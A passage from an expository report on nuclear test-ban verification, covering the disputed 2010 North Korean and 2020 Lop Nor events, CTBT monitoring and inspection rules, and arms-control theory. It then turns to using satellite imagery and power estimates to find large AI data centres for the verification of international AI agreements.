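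Schaff, Kim and Richards searched recordings from a seismic station in north-eastern China for signals matching North Korea's declared tests, covering the five days on which De Geer's scenarios placed an explosion. They found none, and concluded that no explosion of more than about a tonne, packed tightly into the rock, had taken place near the test site on those days. De Geer's hypothesis could in principle still hold if the explosion took place in a large cavity, which would muffle the signal 20- to 70-fold. An explosion of 50 to 200 tonnes would then look like one of 0.7 to 10 tonnes, and the search would have missed the lower end of that range. But the gas would have had to leak out within a minute from a chamber built to conceal the explosion.

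In 2015 Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen reported finding a tiny seismic event near North Korea's test site on 12 May 2010, again by matching waveforms. They interpreted it as a nuclear test with a yield of about three tonnes. Kim, Richards and two colleagues then examined recordings from more stations in north-eastern China and concluded in 2017 that the balance of P-waves and S-waves matched that of a small earthquake.

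No government publicly endorsed the claim of a test. Most seismologists who have worked on the case think the 12 May event was natural, but there is still no agreed explanation for the xenon. It might have come from a reactor or a laboratory handling freshly irradiated uranium. Unlike the Kara Sea case, this dispute never reached a formal verdict. It faded because the best seismic evidence counted against a test and nobody could trace the gas to its source.

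### The accusation against China

China carried out its 45 acknowledged tests between 1964 and 1996 at Lop Nor, in the desert of Xinjiang in the west of the country. American suspicions about more recent work there go back several years. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), an August 2019 US compliance report said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018" but did not conclude that it had broken its commitments. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* notes that the 2020 report also accused China of blocking the CTBTO's access to data from its seismic sensors.

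On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them. Liang describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. DiNanno also said that China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons.

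China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before he turned to China. The timing is a reason to examine the claim carefully, but it doesn't change the seismic data.

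Michigan Public (2026) reported that the nuclear weapons analyst Jeffrey Lewis had searched public seismic data for 22 June 2020 and found no signature of an explosion near the Lop Nor test site. Then, on 17 February, the American official Christopher Yeaw said that a magnitude 2.75 event had occurred at 09:18 GMT that day in 2020. The main recording came from PS23, an IMS station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from Lop Nor. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that he would not say how large the explosion was or whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic data.

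### Two statements from Vienna

The CTBTO had responded to DiNanno on the day of his speech. It said the IMS had recorded nothing on 22 June 2020 that looked like a nuclear test, and more detailed analyses had not changed this finding. China's ambassador in Vienna cited the statement to rebut the American claim, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

Eleven days later, after Yeaw's remarks, CTBTO (2026) gave a fuller account. The IMS had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 09:18. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and this data alone was not enough to assess their cause with confidence.

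Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organisation did not mention the two events at first. One possible explanation is that its first statement addressed reports of tests "with yields in the hundreds of tonnes", and nothing in the record looked like a test of that size. DiNanno, however, had mentioned hundreds of tons in connection with the tests that China was preparing. The organisation's two statements can both be true, but the first seemed to clear China, and the second made clear that the network could not do so.

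The second statement also included coordinates for the two events. Osugi puts them well over 100 km from the test site, and they are about 60 km apart. If accurate, they would be strong evidence against a test, as the location was in the Kara Sea case, but they are probably not very accurate. The CTBTO published no margins of error, and NORSAR, which found a signal at the same time from the general region of Lop Nor, warned that the location could not be "tightly constrained".

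NORSAR said that it could neither confirm nor refute a test. It found strong P-waves relative to S-waves, which is what an explosion would produce. But a small earthquake can produce the same pattern, depending on which way the fault slips and where the station is, and NORSAR had a good recording from only one station. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, told Brumfiel that he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence".

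The earthquake near Lop Nor that Gibbons and colleagues identified in 2022 moved the ground about 110 times as much as a magnitude 2.75 event would. For the smaller event, most of the kinds of evidence that settled that case are too weak to distinguish from background noise.

### How large an explosion it could have been

If the magnitude of 2.75 is treated as an mb, the Semipalatinsk formula gives a yield of

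log10(*Y*) = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −2.27,

or about 5 tonnes. The National Research Council's version for small events, which replaces 0.75 with 1.0, gives 20 tonnes. NORSAR's estimate, as Osugi reports it, is 3 to 15 tonnes. The US State Department's is 10 tons, according to Rombach (2026), in *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests*. These figures assume that the device sat tightly in the rock. The table multiplies them by the muffling factors from the earlier experiments and models, in tonnes.

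| Estimate without muffling | Muffled 20-fold | Muffled 40-fold | Muffled 70-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Semipalatinsk formula) | 100 | 200 | 350 |
| 3–15 (NORSAR) | 60–300 | 120–600 | 210–1,050 |
| 10 (US State Department) | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| 20 (formula for small events) | 400 | 800 | 1,400 |

The event could therefore have been anything from a few tonnes to more than a kiloton, if it was an explosion at all. The evidence only weakly supports any of these estimates. The smallest explosion used to derive the Semipalatinsk formula was 230 tonnes, more than 40 times the 5 tonnes the formula gives here. Magnitudes from single stations also scatter by about 0.4, which alone changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.5.

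The column for 70-fold muffling is the least plausible, because that factor is for cavities in salt. A large cavity would need a thick body of salt hundreds of metres down, and the National Research Council found none at the Chinese test site. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that the geology is suitable because the site is "built into a salt lake", but a salt lake has salt at its surface. Liang points out that China's earlier tests at the site took place in granite and other rock, for which the council's factor is 20 to 40.

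A test of a few hundred tonnes would have been useful to China. The National Research Council thought that explosions between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help a state improve its implosion designs, while smaller ones would mainly help with safety tests and simple low-yield devices. China is expanding its arsenal and has far less test data than the United States, which conducted more than a thousand tests. This motive makes a secret test more believable, but it would apply equally to any other tremor near Lop Nor.

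### The double signal

Rombach offers the most detailed argument that the event was a test. If an explosion in a cavity brings down the roof, the collapse produces a second seismic signal, which would account for the two events 12 seconds apart. Rombach says this pattern matches neither natural earthquakes nor typical mining blasts. He adds that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes, after correction for muffling, would be too large for the experiments the treaty permits.

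This explanation has several problems. Small earthquakes often come in pairs or swarms, so two close together are not unusual. A collapse should occur in the same place as the explosion, so the CTBTO's positions would have to be wrong by tens of kilometres. Such errors are possible for signals this weak, but Rombach simply places the event beneath the test site. Correcting for muffling also assumes that the explosion took place in a cavity, which is the point in dispute. A collapse within seconds would suggest that the explosion had damaged the cavity walls, in which case the muffling may have been poor and the yield smaller. Yeaw himself spoke of a single explosion.

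Rombach still concludes that the evidence is inconclusive, but argues that governments should take the accusation seriously because China has offered no convincing alternative explanation. China's silence is weak evidence, because a government that had not tested might be unable to explain a faint tremor in a remote desert, and one with military secrets at the site would have reasons to say little whether or not it had tested.

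### Looking from above and searching the records again

Satellite images did not help much. Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant activity or change. But they had only two images, taken three months apart, of one part of a very large site. Builders could have finished the work before March, and a well-contained explosion of a few hundred tonnes in a deep cavity might not disturb the surface. The construction that other analysts have found at Lop Nor, including new tunnels, shows that China is investing in the site, but similar work is visible at the American and Russian test sites.

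Rodgers and Bermudez also searched earthquake databases. The only event they considered was a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 km away at 18:38 local time (10:38 GMT), 80 minutes after the alleged test. It appears to be the event that the IDC's reviewed bulletin lists for that minute with an mb of 3.87, and nobody has suggested that it was the explosion.

In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched the IMS recordings again with waveform cross-correlation. The reviewed bulletin for the wider region seems to be complete only down to about mb 4.0, so many smaller events must be missing from it. In earlier trials, analysts checking cross-correlation results found 50 to 70 per cent more valid events than the bulletin contained.

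Because early news reports gave a date but no clear time, Kitov processed three days of data, from 21 to 23 June, for an area of roughly 580,000 square kilometres around Lop Nor. The templates came from 76 well-recorded events in and around the area. At each station, the computer marked a detection whenever the signal resembled a template, with the threshold set to allow about one detection a minute. Most of these would be chance matches, so a second step kept only groups of detections at several stations whose arrival times fitted a common source near the template event to within two seconds. This step gave more weight to stations that usually record events from that place.

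The search produced 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, where the bulletin had one. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00, while an even spread over the day would have put about 11 in those hours. Kitov takes this as a sign that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. No analyst had reviewed the list, so some of the events may be false.

Kitov does not single out an event at 09:18, and the method may not be able to find one. It can lower the detection threshold by about a factor of ten, which here would mean from about mb 4 to about mb 3, still slightly above 2.75. It works best when the new event is close to an old one with a similar source. Liang cites a 2020 report in which Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin suggested that templates from known test sites might reveal explosions of only a few tons. But a muffled explosion in a new tunnel might not resemble the old tests closely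 enough.

The 30 events are more useful as a measure of background seismic activity. They average ten a day, so if they were scattered evenly, a circle with a radius of 100 km would contain one about every two days. But they cluster around mines and active faults, and the rate close to the test site may be much lower. Still, a small tremor somewhere around Lop Nor on a given day is not unusual.

The significance of the coincidence therefore depends on why the United States chose 22 June 2020. If an intercepted message or an informant pointed to that date before anyone looked at the seismic data, a tremor with explosion-like waves would substantially support the accusation. If analysts found the date by searching years of recordings for suspicious signals, they were bound to find such a tremor eventually. The United States has not said which it was. Explanations for why the accusation came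 almost six years after the event are only guesses. Dengler (2026), in *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe*, suspects that machine learning led to a new analysis of the waves, while Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that American experiments with chemical explosives might have helped analysts recognise a hidden test.

Detecting radioactive gas could have settled the dispute, but Osugi notes that nobody has announced a detection. That proves little, because the IMS found no clear trace of xenon after four of North Korea's six much larger tests. A new search would be useless, because any xenon from June 2020 decayed long ago.

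Floyd told the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February that the IMS registers extremely small events but cannot determine the origin of all of them, "at least not with today's technology" (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026). He added that stations could be improved, at a cost, and that the network was never meant to work alone. The treaty provides for consultations and inspections in cases like this one, but only once it enters into force.

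## Treaty documents: who owns the sensors, who sees the data and who judges

The dispute over Lop Nor stalled partly for legal reasons. The CTBTO could describe two faint tremors but had no authority to rule on their cause, and no government could send inspectors. Both limits follow from the treaty, which also specifies where the sensors are located and who runs them.

### Stations on a fixed list

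The negotiators listed the monitoring stations in the treaty. Department of Justice Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998) reproduces the list, which gives each station's type, the state responsible for it and its position to a tenth of a degree. The list includes the Makanchi station that recorded the June 2020 event, as an array at 46.8° N, 82.0° E. One primary seismic station still has "to be determined" in every column.

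Because the list of stations is fixed, the CTBTO cannot respond to a suspicion by placing sensors closer to the suspect. It can add or move a station only if the states directly affected agree. If any other member objects within 90 days, the full conference of members must decide. Adding a new type of sensor is harder. The treaty mentions satellites and electromagnetic-pulse detectors as possibilities, but either would require an amendment. According to Department of Justice Canada, a majority of members must vote for an amendment, and a single vote against defeats it.

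The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) places the IMS under the authority of the organisation's staff in Vienna, but the host states own and operate the stations. A protocol to the treaty (CTBTO, 2023) obliges hosts to let that staff check the equipment and communication links. Authentication shows whether anyone has altered the data, but a host can still withhold them. The data centre must monitor and report the status of every station, so other members will at least notice when one stops sending data.

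CTBTO reports that about $558 million, or 18 per cent of its total resources since 1997, went into the fund for installing and upgrading IMS stations. That is about $1.9 million for each of the 301 stations installed by mid-2025. Running the system for almost three decades has therefore cost much more than building it. The 2025 budget of $139.3 million comes to less than two cents per person on Earth, compared with $140 for Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, but it covers the detection of only one activity.

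Members share the cost according to the United Nations scale of assessments, and a member that falls two years behind on its payments loses its vote. Host states pay most of the running costs of auxiliary seismic stations. Repairs are quicker and cheaper when the host has signed an agreement with the CTBTO on matters such as customs clearance and tax exemptions for equipment, but only 50 of the 89 host states had done so by July 2023.

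### Equal data, separate judgements

Every member is entitled to all the data, raw or processed, free of charge. A state can also ask the data centre to screen events by the state's own criteria, or to help it identify the source of a particular event. The requesting state owns the resulting analysis, but all members can see it.

The protocol leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the member states. The CTBTO therefore does not have to rule against one of its members, and governments that disagree about an event can still trust the same recordings. But a dispute can continue indefinitely because no one has the authority to end it. In the Lop Nor case, China could quote the organisation's first statement in its defence while the United States relied on its own analysis of the data.

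Equal access is also more useful to some states than to others, because a small state without its own specialists cannot exercise its right to check a powerful state's accusation. In August 2025 about 2,000 people in 153 states had accounts for the data, while 34 signatory states had no access. The CTBTO has trained more than 12,700 station operators and data-centre staff since 1999, partly to narrow this gap.

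The treaty also allows states to use "national technical means", such as their own satellites and seismic stations, within the limits of international law. States do not have to share everything they learn this way. A few members therefore know much more than the others, although all have the same IMS data.

### What an inspection could do

Once the treaty is in force, a state that suspects another of a violation should first ask it for an explanation, and the suspected state has 48 hours to answer. The asking state can request an inspection if the answer does not satisfy it or if it prefers not to wait. The request must rest on IMS data, technical information from national means, or both, so an informant's tip would not be enough.

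| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 96 hours after the request | The Executive Council votes on the inspection |
| 6 days after the request | Inspectors arrive in the country |
| 25 days after approval | Inspectors report on their progress; the search continues unless a majority of the council stops it |
| 60 days after approval | The inspection ends, unless the council extends it by up to 70 days |

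The schedule is tight because the evidence fades. More than half of any xenon-133 decays in the six days between the request and the inspectors' arrival.

An inspection will need votes in favour from at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members. No single state has a veto, but any 22 members can block an inspection by voting against it, abstaining or being absent. Even if all 17 members from North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe supported a request, it would need 13 votes from other regions.

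The team can have up to 40 people, none of them from the accusing or the accused state. It must begin with the less intrusive techniques, such as photography and sampling. It can use radar and other methods to search for buried cavities only after the council lets the inspection continue, and drilling for radioactive samples requires a separate majority vote.

The host has considerable power to protect its secrets. It may cover sensitive equipment and restrict instruments to showing only whether relevant radioactivity is present. It can also declare restricted sites of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total, which is 5 per cent of the largest permitted search area. Inspectors may work up to the boundary of such a site and look at its open ground. If they can show that they need to go inside, the host must let some of them in, on terms negotiated between them.

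The host nevertheless makes the final decision on access. If it limits access, it must try to demonstrate its compliance in some other way, and the inspectors' report has to describe how much access they had. A state with something to hide could therefore keep the team out of a tunnel, but doing so would draw attention to the tunnel.

### What detection is for

The IMS detects explosions only after they happen, so it can prevent tests only if governments believe beforehand that other states would probably find out. Detection does not have to be perfect for this to work. If a weapons programme needs four tests and each has an even chance of escaping notice, the chance that all four escape is one in 16. This assumes that the chances are independent, but a tester who finds a good way to muffle one explosion can use it again.

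Deterrence also depends on whether a government fears exposure. North Korea never signed the treaty and wanted its tests to be known. It kept testing despite United Nations sanctions. The people who worry Bostrom most do not care what happens to them afterwards, so the prospect of exposure would not stop them either.

An alarm that comes after a nuclear test is still useful because other governments have time to act between a state's first test and any use of its weapons. If the first detectable sign of a threat is an attack, the same kind of alarm can only help governments respond to the attack.

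The IMS cannot detect anyone designing, building or storing a warhead. Some bombs do not need a test. The United States dropped a simple uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design first, and South Africa later built six bombs without an acknowledged test. The test ban mainly obstructs more advanced designs, which a state would hesitate to rely on untested. Other inspectors, chiefly those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), are responsible for finding the material for a bomb.

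### What else the sensors record

The sensors record far more than nuclear tests, though they do not monitor populations. An IMS seismic array near Malyn in Ukraine picked up Russian strikes after the invasion of 2022. Ben Dando and his colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that they had used its data to identify more than 1,200 explosions in three provinces between February and November 2022, far more than public sources had reported. Hydrophones detect ships, and they also recorded the loss of the submarine San Juan.

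Seismometers can detect changes in activity across a whole city. Seismologists examined records from 268 stations around the world and found that human-made ground vibrations fell by as much as half during the 2020 lockdowns. Most IMS stations are in quieter places, but their instruments work the same way.

None of these recordings identifies a person. A vibration from a city combines the movements of thousands of people and vehicles, and a radionuclide filter holds particles from a day's air over a wide region. Infrasound is too low-pitched to contain speech. The stations are hundreds of kilometres apart, mostly far from towns. Their location matters as much as the type of instrument, because a seismometer in a block of flats could record somebody's footsteps. A denser network in cities would need privacy rules that the IMS has not needed.

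Governments worried more about what the network might reveal about their armed forces. They limited it to four kinds of sensor at agreed places, required the organisation to use the least intrusive methods that would work, and made it protect confidential military and civil information. They also restricted inspections. The first flight over a search area may last no more than 12 hours, and inspectors on board may carry only binoculars, cameras and position-finding equipment. The host country can restrict flights over sensitive sites and, in exceptional cases, forbid them.

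Verification as a whole intrudes more on privacy than the sensors do. Inspectors take photographs and may enter buildings, and governments combine IMS data with intelligence that can include intercepted messages. If such a message directed the United States' attention to 22 June 2020, then surveillance of people provided information that the network could not.

### Monitoring and military secrets

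The care that governments took over secrecy fits a general theory of arms control. States spend about 2 per cent of world output on their armed forces, and rivals could often save money by agreeing to limits, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections are the obstacle, because monitoring good enough to expose cheating may also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why agreements are rare, because a state could prove its honesty by opening its territory to inspectors.

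Their model has two states, one of which is tempted to arm in secret. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ, and the rival detects it with probability τ. Success reveals itself. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future benefits, a deal without inspections can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

*G* is what the cheat gains by becoming armed, and *S* is the benefit of the deal, which the rival can withdraw if it discovers the cheating. The right side is the temptation to cheat and the left side is the expected punishment. If λ is 0.1, *k* is 1, *G* is 50 and *S* is 10, the temptation is 4, and the deal holds only if the rival has at least a one in three chance of detecting each attempt.

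If the rival's own spies and satellites cannot achieve that, inspections might. But inspections may also improve the rival's chances in a war so much that it would do better to break the deal and attack. The first state will foresee this and refuse to let inspectors in.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods that account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. They did not limit aircraft or armies, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its forces were. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces, although it no longer had the weapons inspectors were looking for. Inspectors would have learned how his guards protected him, and the CIA, which was trying to overthrow him, had already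 penetrated inspection teams.

The third case, the Cold War, includes a way round the problem. The United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them on its own soil. The 1987 treaty instead relied on more limited inspections. These included a sensor at a missile factory to show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The test-ban rule that lets a host limit radiation measurements to a yes-or-no answer works on the same principle.

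The IMS mostly supports the theory. Large nuclear tests resemble battleships because other states can detect them from outside the tester's territory. A seismic record of an explosion also reveals little about the tester's other forces. The CTBTO is a third party, and Coe and Vaynman suggest using one as another way to reduce the risk of monitoring. Inspections carry greater risks, and for these the negotiators added a difficult vote, restricted sites and a final say for the host.

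The theory explains less about why states have not ratified the treaty. When the US Senate rejected it in 1999, opponents mainly argued that small tests could escape detection and that the United States might need to test its own warheads again. The second objection is not about monitoring, because even perfect, harmless sensors would not satisfy a government that wants to keep the option of testing.

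Coe and Vaynman also assume in their model that the monitoring state never mistakes honest behaviour for cheating. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, but that a deal becomes harder to sustain as the rate rises, because honest states may be punished anyway. The June 2020 event shows how false alarms could arise with explosions too small for the network to detect reliably.

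Nuclear tests are also an unusually easy case because they are rare, have almost no civil use and usually take place at isolated sites. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the more common problem of technologies with both civilian and military uses. The more widely armed forces and industry use a technology, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to come across. An article in War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's warning to agreements on AI. It adds that some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted parity, and that rivals may be unwilling to accept parity in AI if winning the race could bring a lasting monopoly.

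### Rules without legal force

The treaty takes effect only when 44 listed states have all ratified it. These states helped to conclude the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. The requirement was meant to ensure that no country with relevant technology could stay outside the treaty, but it also allows any of the 44 to delay the treaty for everyone.

Nine states are keeping the treaty from entering into force. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023. It said it was matching the US position, and that it would remain a signatory and keep its monitoring stations running.

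Until all nine ratify, there is no Executive Council to vote on an inspection, and states are not legally bound to send data. Even after ratification, any member may leave with six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wants the nuclear-armed states to agree on voluntary measures at their test sites in the meantime. Campaigners proposed this as early as 2005, but some governments dismissed it as premature.

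### Stations that went silent

The most serious doubt about a host's cooperation concerned Russia. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile test site on the White Sea killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. American analysts thought a nuclear-powered cruise missile had failed. *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast* (Finnegan, 2019) reports that two Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data on 10 August and two more on 13 August. By then only two of Russia's seven were transmitting, according to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019).

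Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". On 20 August Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said that two were working again and sending some of the missing data, and praised the Russian operators for their cooperation. But the same day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, defended the country's right to withhold data. *Russia to nuclear test ban monitor* (Osborn and Kiselyova, 2019) reports Russia's position that the accident was none of the organisation's business and that sharing radiation data was voluntary. A CTBTO spokesperson agreed that sharing the data was "not binding".

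The timing makes a purely technical fault hard to believe. Zerbo published a simulation in which a plume from the accident reached Dubna and Kirov on 10 and 11 August, just as the first stations stopped sending data. Anne Pellegrino, an analyst in California, said in DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* that Russia seemed to be keeping others from learning about a release of radiation. The isotopes in the air could have helped foreign experts work out what kind of weapon had failed. No one has proved that Russia switched the stations off, but if it did, it acted as Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts, because a sensor it had accepted for detecting nuclear tests was about to reveal a different military secret.

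Ryabkov had a point about the organisation's mandate, since a missile accident is not a nuclear test. Russia also told the IAEA that the convention on reporting nuclear accidents did not apply, because the facility was not peaceful. In Dawn's *Global network’s nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019), Jeffrey Lewis argued that the network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. His argument is convincing for a nuclear explosion that stations in many countries would record, but less so for a small release of radioactive material, which may be detectable only at the nearest stations.

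The American complaint about China's stations is weaker. In April 2020 the United States accused China of blocking data from them. *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball 2020) quotes the CTBTO's explanation that data from the certified Chinese stations stopped in 2018, when their testing and certification ended, and resumed in August 2019, after China and the CTBTO had agreed on contracts for operating them. Only five of the 12 stations China was due to complete were involved, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Adds Monitoring Stations*. China's foreign ministry replied to the wider American charges by defending China's support for the treaty and pointing out that Washington had said it would not seek ratification.

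The full American report two months later was more cautious and admitted that there were "other, more plausible explanations" for the missing data than a secret test (The Washington Times, 2020). The next year's report did not repeat the accusation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Still, a contract dispute had stopped the stations from sending data for more than a year, and no rule in force obliged China to restore the data sooner. The gap cannot explain the uncertainty about the event of June 2020, because the Chinese data had flowed with almost no interruption since September 2019, according to a CTBTO spokeswoman in Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern*.

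## Estimates and satellite observation: finding large AI data centres

Companies train and run advanced AI models in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips. A data centre can use as much electricity as a city. Some researchers have proposed international limits on the largest training runs, and a government that accepted such limits would want to know whether its rivals were hiding data centres. Governments can search for them by satellite without the host country's consent, so the host cannot switch off the sensor the way Russia may have switched off its radionuclide stations in 2019.

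### What AI researchers take from nuclear verification

Studies of how to verify an AI treaty often cite nuclear arms control, but they draw more on inspections than on the IMS. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews nuclear non-proliferation agreements, American-Russian missile treaties and test bans. Baker finds no known major failure by the strongest verification system for each kind of agreement, although the IMS's record consists mainly of North Korea's six declared tests.

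Baker's proposals for AI rely mostly on inspecting chips. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that nobody had tampered with mechanisms built into the chips, which would help show whether a training run had broken the rules. Baker also recommends starting with an incomplete system and strengthening it later, because all the strongest nuclear systems followed weaker ones. The IMS fits this pattern, since its designers learned from the seismologists' trials of the 1980s and 1990s.

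The IAEA's experience is more relevant to hidden data centres than the test-ban network's. Its inspectors check nuclear material at sites states have declared. Baker reports that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under the agency's standard safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that those safeguards missed, and Iraq's programme operated in buildings next to declared ones. Many states have since given the agency wider powers to investigate, yet it still depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. There is a worldwide sensor network for nuclear explosions but none for secret nuclear plants. A data centre is more like a plant, because it stays in one place for years and usually has a legitimate use.

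*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect a forbidden data centre or training run. Two of them, satellite observation and electricity monitoring, resemble the IMS because they can work without access to the site. As precedents for satellite observation, the paper cites commercial images of new tunnels at Lop Nor and the IAEA's use of satellite images. For electricity monitoring, it cites economists who have used China's power consumption to question the country's official growth figures.

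Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track AI chips from the factory onwards than rely on finding secret data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapted an IAEA framework and developed six layers of verification that use security features in chips, devices attached to chips, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a determined state could evade satellite detection.

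### What a data centre gives off

Almost all the electricity that a data centre uses turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts of power. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. A site of this size releases as much energy as a one-kiloton explosion roughly every five days, but it does so gradually, mostly as warm air and water vapour. No shock wave reaches a distant station, so monitors have to look at the site itself.

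A 10-megawatt facility can fit into about 2,000 square metres, so it gives off about 5 kilowatts of heat per square metre, or about five times the strength of full sunlight. To remove this heat, the operator needs large cooling equipment outside the building, such as cooling towers, which evaporate water, or chillers, which work like refrigerators. Many of these units have fans on top that are visible in satellite photographs.

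According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a row of backup generators beside the building and a nearby electrical substation also help to distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that analysts can recognise the main features in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres. A person would fill about one pixel at that resolution, so the method cannot identify individuals.

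Thermal cameras can show whether a site is running. The British company SatVu (2025) published a 3.5-metre-resolution image showing heat from the cooling systems and electrical equipment of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. The company launched another thermal satellite in March 2026.

Coarser temperature measurements are much harder to interpret. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) used satellite data to compare ground temperatures around thousands of data centres before and after they opened, and found an average rise of about 2°C at the sites and 1°C as far as 4.5 km away. Waste heat can hardly explain warming over such a wide area. Even 100 megawatts, spread evenly over a circle of 4.5 km radius, adds only about 1.6 watts per square metre, less than 1 per cent of average sunlight. Most of the 8,472 locations in the sample must draw far less than that,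 because only a small minority of the world's data centres draw even 10 megawatts. Much of the warming may have come from new roofs, roads and neighbouring buildings, which would accompany almost any development.

Electricity records can also help identify a data centre, because its demand stays high and fairly steady, while most commercial buildings use more power by day than at night. But monitors need the electricity company's cooperation, or spies, to obtain the records, and a site with its own power plant may not appear in them.

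Construction gives the earliest warning. The Federation of American Scientists puts the usual time from concept to opening at 18 to 30 months. During that time, satellites can photograph the cleared land, the foundations and the steel frame. Before the roof goes on, they may also show the floor layout for rows of computers. Training a large model then takes weeks or months. Unlike the IMS, satellites could therefore give a warning before the owner of a large data centre has trained anything in it.

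### How analysts find and measure sites

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a database of 96 large AI data centres. Their computers have a combined power capacity of 15.1 gigawatts. The largest by this measure is Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts.

Epoch estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. It calculated this share using a separate estimate of how many AI chips companies have sold. The photographs alone could not have shown how much capacity was missing. The missing capacity is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States.

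Epoch usually learns of sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then uses images to find their exact locations. For example, it learned from the *New York Times* about Amazon data centres in Mississippi. Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of Madison County, saw a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. The researchers sometimes find sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for a Meta one in Ohio.

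The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images better for following construction at a known site than for finding an unknown one. Cost is one difficulty. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so a single set covering China would cost about $144 million, more than the CTBTO's annual budget. A government with its own satellites would not pay that price, but people or software would still have to examine the images. A seismic network, by contrast, detects a large enough explosion wherever it happens.

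Once Epoch has found a site, it can estimate the computers' power demand from the cooling equipment:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers. Epoch estimates the capacity of a cooling unit from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans, using specifications for hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The researchers calculated almost exactly the same figure from the towers' water flow, which was listed in a permit.

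Most estimates are less precise. Epoch estimates that four out of five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true power. But it measured the errors partly on sites it had used to adjust the model, so the model may do worse elsewhere. The estimates also depend on identifying the type of cooling correctly. Epoch's first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

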